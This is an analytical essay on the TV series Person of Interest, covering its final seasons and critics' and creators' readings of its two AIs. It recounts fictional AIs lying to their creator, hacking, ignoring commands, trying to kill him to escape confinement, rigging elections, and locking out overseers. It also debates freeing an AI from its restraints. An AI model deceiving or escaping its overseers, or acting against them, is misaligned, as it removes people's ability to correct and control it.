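"Prophets", broadcast on 21 October 2014, contrasts the two sides. Samaritan rigs the election for governor of New York, then kills the winner so that her running mate, whom Greer can manage, takes office. It does something similar in 57 other places. Its agent Martine Rousseau shoots a hotel receptionist for being slow to answer a question. Samaritan next targets Simon Lee, a pollster whose forecast was right, for death. Root fights Martine so that he can escape, and is shot twice. Finch's side also uses dishonest methods. He and Root had planned to blackmail the governor-elect, and he saves Simon's life by convincing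 him that his correct calculations were wrong.

Root and Martine both follow orders from a voice in the ear. The A.V. Club wrote that Root had been on the way to becoming "a robotic minion like Martine" and that the warmth of Finch's team may have changed her. As far as the episode shows, nobody around Martine would object to what she does, whereas Finch argues with Root constantly and the Machine sometimes tells her to put the gun down.

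By this point Root rarely hears from the Machine. It can't speak to her without Samaritan noticing, so it hides new identities in telephone static and a map in an infomercial. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* quotes her telling Finch, "She was supposed to remake the world. Now, God's on the run." Amy Acker told TVLine that autumn that Root trusts the Machine to have a plan because "that's kind of the only way to go on". This is closer to ordinary religious faith than her devotion in the hospital, where the voice answered her. Acker also said that Root had been listening to Finch all along and had learned the lessons the Machine was trying to teach her.

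### The 43 versions

Finch has less faith in the Machine. In "Prophets", he tells Root that he built 43 versions of it and that only one did not try to "trick or kill" him. He could control even that one only "by crippling it", taking away its voice and memory. Now it has both again, and it terrifies him. He argues that people are born friendly while an AI is born only with objectives, and that the Machine may one day find the team expendable.

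The flashbacks show three of the failures, all from late 2001:

- On 13 October, a version has added to its own code. When Finch asks about this, it claims that he wrote the addition himself.
- On 29 November, a version refuses Ingram access, and when he tries to log in from his own computer it starts hacking that. It ignores Finch's commands until he cuts it off.
- On 31 December, Finch refuses to let a version out. It overheats a server to start a fire, so that the gas meant to put out the flames will suffocate him.

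Only the last of these versions tries to kill Finch. Nice Girls TV's *PERSON OF INTEREST ROUNDTABLE* admired how each one was already pushing against its limits. The version that runs the next day becomes the Machine.

These are good reasons to be careful with new AIs, but they prove less about the Machine itself. Finch kept the one version that passed his tests. It might have passed because it had learned to care about people or because it was better at hiding what it wanted, and the first failure shows that such AIs do lie. In 2001, Finch could not tell which explanation was right. By 2014, though, he also has more than a year of evidence of how the Machine behaves when free, with its voice and memory back, and in that time it has sent people to save strangers. Doux Reviews complained that the 43 versions looked like a retcon, a later change to a story's past, and that Finch's talk of an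 uncaring Machine seemed inconsistent with his old worry that it was too attached to him.

Root answers that Finch is the difference between the Machine and Samaritan. She used to think he had spoiled a perfect design. Now she believes that what he taught the Machine matters most, and so concedes much of his case for having been careful. A reader at Doux Reviews pointed out a problem with her answer, asking what happens when Finch dies if he is the only difference.

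### Whether to let the Machine fight

The fifth season, in May and June 2016, starts with the Machine compressed into a briefcase after Samaritan attacks it. Finch rebuilds it on 300 PlayStation consoles, but it malfunctions at first. In "SNAFU" it cannot tell past from present and relives the 42 times that Finch destroyed it. It classes him and Root as threats, locks them out and sends an amateur assassin after Reese. Root has herself anaesthetised so that it can't use the implant against her. Finch persuades it to stop, but for a while the thing he feared has happened, though because of damage rather than malice.

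In "ShotSeeker", Finch and Root pit a small copy of the Machine against a small copy of Samaritan, both sealed off from the outside world. Samaritan's copy wins all of their tens of billions of fights. Meanwhile, the real Samaritan releases a lethal flu so that it can collect people's DNA when they come for vaccination, and it plans to use the DNA to decide who may live. Root pleads with Finch to let the Machine attack. He refuses because he fears any superintelligence without inhibitions, including his own.

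In 2012 Root had argued that caging the Machine wronged it. Now she argues that everyone will lose if it can't fight. This argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on whether the Machine is alive. The danger of an unrestrained Machine is uncertain, while Samaritan is already killing people. The simulations support her only in part. They show that the Machine will lose as it stands, but not that it would win without its limits or that anyone could restrain it afterwards.

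The Machine loses its limits in stages. Finch's hidden code had freed it in 2013, but in the fifth season he decides to close the rebuilt system. Before he does, Root gives it a program for defending itself. Despite her impatience, she leaves it to Finch alone to activate the program, as she tells him in "The Day the World Went Away", broadcast on 31 May. In the same episode he decides to see whether the Machine will choose a voice and a name for itself.

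Samaritan has found Finch by then. Root and Shaw rescue him, and Root drives him away under fire. TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’s Amy Acker on Root’s New Beginning* quotes their argument in the car, in which Root says that she walked in darkness until Finch guided her to light, but that "sometimes you have to fight a little". Finch calls their resistance an "extinction burst", a psychologist's term for the flurry of activity just before a habit dies out. Then a sniper named Jeff Blackwell fires at him, and Root takes the bullet. Blackwell's number was one of the 30 the Machine produced on its faulty first restart, and the team had dismissed him as harmless.

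Acker told TV Insider that the Machine was "kind of Root's first love" and that Root had never feared dying for it. But she also said that Root had given up the idea that humanity was bad code, and that her love for Shaw at times made her question her loyalty to the Machine. In the previous episode, for example, Shaw returns from months of torture as Samaritan's captive and threatens to shoot herself. Root says that she will die too if Shaw does, which would have left the Machine without its interface. By the time Root took the bullet for Finch, she hardly had to choose between the Machine and her friends. Acker said in TVLine's *Person Of Interest's Amy Acker* that Root had always known Finch was the priority because the Machine needed him.

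The police arrest Finch. In custody he announces that he is finished with his old principles and will kill Samaritan. A phone rings, and when he hears Root's voice he asks if it is her. It is the Machine, which has chosen her voice, and this is how Finch learns that she is dead. He asks it for help, giving it the permission he had refused Root. It lets out every prisoner in the building so that he can walk away. He has asked for the kind of favouritism that he wrote his ground rules to prevent.

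Root had told him that nobody really dies while the Machine lives, because it knows people so well that they persist in it as information. Acker was more careful. She said that the Machine could copy Root with 99 per cent accuracy, and wondered about the remaining 1 per cent. A very good imitation would comfort Root's friends whether or not any part of her survived in it.

### The world without the Machine

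Finch now has a virus, ICE-9, that can destroy Samaritan but will also destroy the Machine and much of the world's computing. In ".exe", which aired on 14 June, the Machine shows him how his friends would have lived if he had never built it. In that world, Root works for Greer and Samaritan, and Greer sends her to kill a senator who has become difficult.

The simulation is unflattering to Root's faith. She believed that she had recognised something perfect, but it suggests that she would have served whichever powerful intelligence reached her first. It is only a prediction, and the Machine has an obvious interest in a story where its absence ruins everyone. But the Machine is using the story to persuade Finch to release a virus that will kill both it and Samaritan. It wants him to see that Samaritan would have arisen anyway, with nobody to oppose it. The Machine has known the spoken password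 all along and could have imitated his voice, but it leaves the decision to Finch, who releases the virus. The Machine was free to overrule its maker and chose not to, which is the best evidence in the series that Root was right to trust it.

"return 0", a week later, complicates that. Samaritan's agents have dug up Root's body and used her implant to find the team. The Machine tells Shaw that it should have had Root cremated but didn't have the heart, so its attachment to her has put the team in danger. When a last copy of Samaritan escapes to a satellite, somebody has to send a copy of the Machine after it from a rooftop that a missile is about to hit. Finch locks Reese in a vault and goes to die there himself, but his roof has no antenna. Reese is on the building next door with the real briefcase, because the Machine told him the plan, and he willingly dies in Finch's place. After 42 versions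 that tried to trick or kill Finch, the one he trusted has also helped to trick him, to save his life.

The Machine spends its last minutes in Root's form, talking to Finch and then keeping Reese company. Its copy destroys Samaritan's copy, and the virus destroys both originals. Finch goes back to Grace. A week later the surviving copy, which has no admin to report to, downloads itself to the computers in the team's empty hideout and rings a payphone as Shaw walks past.

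## How makers, critics and scholars have read the story (2012 to 2026)

Jonathan Nolan says the series was always about AI, but television executives were less keen on the idea. According to Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, the executives originally wanted to avoid mentioning where the numbers came from, but Nolan's fellow producer Greg Plageman insisted that viewers had to know about the Machine. Even so, he and Nolan were reluctant at first to call it a character.

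By Comic-Con in July 2013, after Finch had freed the Machine, Nolan was saying that Finch had created a life and then, by stopping its growth, "turned it back into a machine" (Gizmodo, *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity*). Root told Finch much the same thing on the way to Maryland. Nolan reasoned that growth is a defining feature of life on Earth, but that is weak evidence, since cities grow too. He also called the Machine benevolent because it saves people, but Finch built it to do that, and a smoke alarm saves people without being benevolent. Nolan had better evidence in Ingram's impression that the Machine wanted him to start rescuing people on the irrelevant list, because nobody had told it to get them rescued.

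Amy Acker said at the same event that Root "thinks setting the Machine free is the greater good for everyone". That motive is kinder than any Root expresses in 2012, when she complains about the wrong done to the Machine and shows little interest in what its freedom would do for people.

In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, from January 2014, Nolan said the Machine was less like a single mind than like the CIA, which in 1959 had one group trying to assassinate Fidel Castro while another tried to befriend him. The Machine can have one relationship with Finch and a different one with Root, and be sincere in both. Root's version of the Machine is the one that speaks to Control through her, though Nolan thought this made what it said no less valid. It does make Root's faith riskier, because she knows only the part of the Machine that talks to her,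 and another part could be working against her.

The makers spoke most openly about religion when the series was ending. In The A.V. Club's 2016 article *exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world*, Nolan said of superintelligence that "it's as if there were no gods and we made them". Plageman said that Root and Greer were both preaching loyalty to a greater god, only to different machines. Nolan added that many of the people who work for Samaritan believe in what it stands for, so Root's sincerity doesn't show that she chose well. Plageman sounded rather like Root when he asked what the point was of rebuilding the Machine if Finch was only going to restrain it again.

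In TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on Finch’s New Mindset, Root’s Evolution*, published after Root's death, Nolan said that she had been looking since childhood for "something beyond good and evil" in which she could take solace. The Machine, however, turned out to have firm views on good and evil, and argued with her about murdering her psychiatrist. Nolan described her end as a new beginning, in which she is uploaded into the Machine and becomes it, and said she would always have wanted this. Acker's doubt about the missing 1 per cent seems more sensible. Nolan was careful to say that the episode challenges Finch's philosophy without showing that it was wrong all along.

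By May 2025, people were talking to Nolan about *Person of Interest* more than about almost anything else he had made. In Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), he claimed no gift for prophecy, since the pieces "were right there if you cared to look at them". He had begun thinking about AI in 2006, while writing the film *Interstellar*, and had later sought out Elon Musk and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He now thinks people are living just before "the emergence of another sentient species on our planet". But in a 2024 interview, which Semafor also quotes, he said he was more afraid of people misusing AI or being misled by it than of robots, which is much the same reason Finch gave Root for sealing the Machine.

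### Is the Machine a god?

The reviewer at Doux Reviews thought Root was delusional until the episode "/", in March 2014. If believing in God means believing in "a benevolent, omniscient force", the reviewer then asked, who could say that the Machine wasn't God, or at least an imitation of one? The reviewer compared Root's contempt for Cyrus Wells's vague faith to one zealot looking down on another, except that Root's god speaks in her ear.

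The definition leaves out a good deal. Most people who believe in God think God made the world, but the Machine has a maker and a date of birth, which Root recites to Carmichael. It isn't omniscient either, since it has to estimate its chances. Even a kind, all-knowing being might deserve gratitude and a great deal of trust, but not worship. Worship usually involves surrendering some of one's own judgment, and Root's judgment improves when she has to use it. One reader of the review thought that Root had disobeyed the Machine and stopped treating it as a god when she saved Cyrus instead of going after the processor. Others were impatient with the whole relationship, and one called it "too much".

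Albert L. Shepherd V, a doctoral candidate in divinity, gave the series a Christian reading in *The Machine of the Knowledge of Good and Evil*, published in First Things just before the fourth season began in September 2014. He compares mass surveillance to the forbidden tree in Eden because it offers people something like God's knowledge and tempts them to do without God. He therefore argues that a government that watches everyone and demands their trust is setting itself up as an idol. His main evidence is Finch's reply, "I would beware of false idols," to an enemy who wants to build a more powerful Machine as humanity's perfect ruler. Shepherd mentions Root only as a hacker who serves as the Machine's prophet. He admires Finch and Reese, who regard the Machine with suspicion and give up their own identities to save strangers.

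This fits Samaritan very well, but it fits the Machine less clearly. Shepherd contrasts Adam, who exalted himself, with Christ, who gave up his life for others. Two years later, the writers had the Machine help persuade Finch to release the virus that would destroy it. The Machine doesn't exalt itself as Shepherd's idols do, though he could still call worshipping it idolatry, since that depends on what it is and not on how well it behaves.

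A blog post, *Welcome to the Machine* (2015), called the series the source of "the most interesting theological discourses on television these days", but said Greer still lacked a motive to match the other characters'. Nolan had offered one a year earlier, when he told Gizmodo that Greer had grown up in England during the Blitz, served in the Cold War and concluded that "humans make terrible rulers".

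### The god that reforms its worshipper

In PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, written after the series ended, the critic Abigail Nussbaum observed that nearly everyone who deals directly with the two AIs, apart from Finch, regards them as something like gods. They want different kinds of god. Greer wants one that will impose order, as does Claire Mahoney, a young woman who lost her parents in a senseless accident and whom Samaritan recruits through an online treasure hunt. Nussbaum sees the Machine as accepting that human life is messy and not trying to control it. By that division, the Root of 2012, who admired the Machine for being perfect and rational, belonged with Greer and Claire, though she was lucky that the god who answered her was the Machine.

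Nussbaum reads Finch's story as a version of *Frankenstein*, in which he creates a living thing, becomes afraid of it and hands it to the government to use as it likes. She thinks the writers work hard to show that the Machine is alive and can suffer, which would make Finch's treatment of it abuse. The comparison is only partly fair, because Victor Frankenstein runs from his creature on the night it wakes, while Finch spent years teaching his. Finch also had better reason to be afraid, as Nussbaum acknowledges, since earlier versions had tried to deceive or kill him.

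She also argues that the last scene of "Firewall" changes how viewers understand the surveillance footage shown all season. They had taken it for the Machine's tools, but when Reese speaks to the street camera, they see him through it and realise that somebody is looking. The next episode showed that Finch had arranged the telephone call in advance, but that doesn't undermine her point that viewers had been watching from the Machine's point of view.

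Nussbaum writes that Root "loves the Machine as it deserves to be loved, but also hates people". The Machine accepts the freedom Root wanted for it and keeps what Finch taught it about the value of life. It then chooses Root as its interface as a way of reforming her, though the choice looks reckless at first. An exchange in the episode "/" supports this. Root asks Finch how badly he had to break the Machine to make it care so much about people. He answers that this didn't break it but made it work, and that he would like to do the same for her.

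What Finch taught the Machine is hard to live by. In "If-Then-Else", from the fourth season, Samaritan's agents trap the team and the Machine runs through escape plans, most of which end in somebody's death. Flashbacks show Finch teaching it chess, then explaining that he dislikes the game because it comes from an age when some people counted for more than others. He says people are "not a thing that you can sacrifice". The plan the Machine chooses still ends with Samaritan capturing Shaw. Nussbaum points out that the Machine has also lived through every plan it rejected, and that such an existence could make a single life seem unimportant. The Machine evidently doesn't see life that way, but a mind with the same powers and no such teacher might.

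These readings differ on how the story treats Root's faith. Shepherd's argument implies that her faith is a mistake, even if the Machine is the better of the two gods. Hyunjung Rhee, in a 2018 study of the series, also finds a warning against blind faith in machines, along with messages about the control of data and the spread of AI. The Doux Reviews critic nearly agreed with Root, and Nolan's account of her death makes it sound like a reward. Nussbaum's reading explains the most. Root was right that the Machine was more than a system but wrong about what was good in it, and it corrected her before it adopted her voice. A warning against *blind* faith also fits this reading if it applies to Root as she was in 2013, when she reached the empty vault. By the end, her trust rested on three years of watching what the Machine did, and it had survived many arguments.

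### A story about fear

*The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction*, by Marta Fernández Morales and María Isabel Menéndez Menéndez (2016), focuses on how Root's warnings affect an audience more than on whether she is right. It applies the sociologist Frank Furedi's ideas to selected moments from the first four seasons. Furedi argues that since the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western societies have stopped asking how probable a disaster is and started acting on whatever is possible. People then come to see themselves as vulnerable and in need of protection, and put up with more surveillance.

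The two scholars find this in the series in two forms:

- Anybody may be the enemy. Any number may be a killer's, and loving husbands and fragile-looking women turn out to be dangerous.
- Ordinary people can do little for themselves. The scholars count 16 victims and 7 aggressors among the numbers of the first season, and 20 victims and 1 perpetrator in the third. Most of the victims are terrified until the heroes arrive.

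The scholars describe Root as a "postmodern soothsayer" and a spokesperson for precaution. She repeatedly predicts catastrophe if people don't protect the Machine, and warns at the end of the fourth season that if it dies, nobody will want to see the world they wake up in. The scholars acknowledge that the series shows torture, illegal detention and corrupt officials, but find these hints of criticism timid. The heroes never consider political action, and Vigilance, the one group that openly resists surveillance, turns out to be Decima's creation. They conclude that the series reinforces the fear that followed the attacks.

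The point about Vigilance is strong, because Greer sets up the only organised protest in the story to make surveillance look necessary, and viewers never see an honest version of it. Nussbaum, who likes the series much more, has a related complaint that it never challenges the assumption that the United States would have suffered repeated terrorist attacks without the Machine, and that this undermines any criticism it makes of surveillance.

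The count of numbers supports the scholars' argument less than they suppose. If 20 out of 21 people are victims, a regular viewer of the third season would learn that the stranger under surveillance is almost certainly harmless, which would hardly teach suspicion. Picking moments to fit a theory also makes it easy to miss the ones that don't fit. It is hard to see helplessness in Carter, who begins the series as an ordinary detective and brings down HR with some help from Finch's team.

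Within the story, Root's warnings are reasonable, because Samaritan does most of what she says it will. The scholars could object that the writers decide which predictions come true, and that precaution always looks wise in a story where the worst prediction always comes true.

### The writers decide

The same complaint applies to the Machine's goodness. It behaves well once it is free because Nolan and Plageman wanted it to. In Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* in early 2015, Plageman said that nobody knows whether an AI will have a sense of morality, so they decided to create two, one moral and one that "may not be at all". The Machine's restraint is a trait they wrote for a character, so an engineer wondering whether to remove the limits from a real system would learn nothing from it about what that system would do next.

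The writers can be partly defended because they also showed a free AI doing harm. Viewers who found the Machine's freedom reassuring also saw Samaritan rig elections and spread influenza. Nolan had promised in 2014 that the contest would be "a lot more complicated" than a good AI against an evil one, but it had become fairly simple by the time of the influenza plot. Samaritan is as fictional as the Machine, however, and showing one good outcome and one bad one doesn't make them equally likely. Finch's record of 42 failures and one success isn't evidence of how often real attempts would go wrong, either.

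But Samaritan is a counterexample to Root's 2012 argument that nobody should cage a mind that understands people. Samaritan understands people too, so by Root's reasoning it should have been freed as well. It doesn't matter that Samaritan is fictional, because a counterexample only has to be possible. Root needed some reason to think that the Machine in particular would behave well, and in the car with Finch she had hardly any. This objection is much weaker against her later plea to let the Machine fight, because by then she had seen how it used its freedom.

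Real devotion to AI has had less basis than Root's. In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future, whose filing referred to an AI "Godhead" that did not yet exist. Root also began by worshipping an AI she had never spoken to, but the Machine existed, answered her and told her to stop killing people. An AI that hasn't been built can't correct its worshippers like this, so they can imagine that it agrees with them about everything.

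### Influence and reputation

It is easier to show that AI researchers influenced the series than that the series influenced them. Besides the people Nolan consulted, he and Plageman discussed the future of AI with the researcher Steve Omohundro for the third-season DVD. Omohundro (2014), in *Person of Interest DVD*, said he was "thrilled" to take part and praised the way the series explored privacy, security and AI, but he did not say it had changed his views. Nolan told Semafor that some people working on AI memory had borrowed from his next series, *Westworld*, in which robots become conscious by recovering supposedly erased memories. The Machine had got around its own nightly deletion three years before *Westworld* began, but Nolan did not credit *Person of Interest* with the same influence. Semafor suspected that the technologists had not been watching CBS. Any effect *Person of Interest*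 has had on AI research or policy remains undocumented.

In the 2012–13 season, when Root first argued for freeing the Machine, *Person of Interest* was the fifth most watched programme in the United States, though it never won much critical recognition. When it ended in 2016, Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* ranked it among the best science fiction series ever broadcast.

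Ten years later, the series has admirers who missed it or had half forgotten it. *When AI represents humanity's hope* (2026), a January column in Le Regard Libre, recommended it as a series in which AI "plays the right role, for once", though this is true of only one of its two AIs. In September, on the fifteenth anniversary of the first episode, Motamayor (2026), in *15 Years Ago Today*, called it one of the best science fiction shows of the 2010s and "surprisingly great", apparently meaning surprising for a CBS show. In October, Wicho (2026), in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, recalled losing track of it years ago because a Spanish channel kept changing its time slot. He found it on Netflix that summer, watched all of it and thought its moral questions were even more relevant now than when it began.
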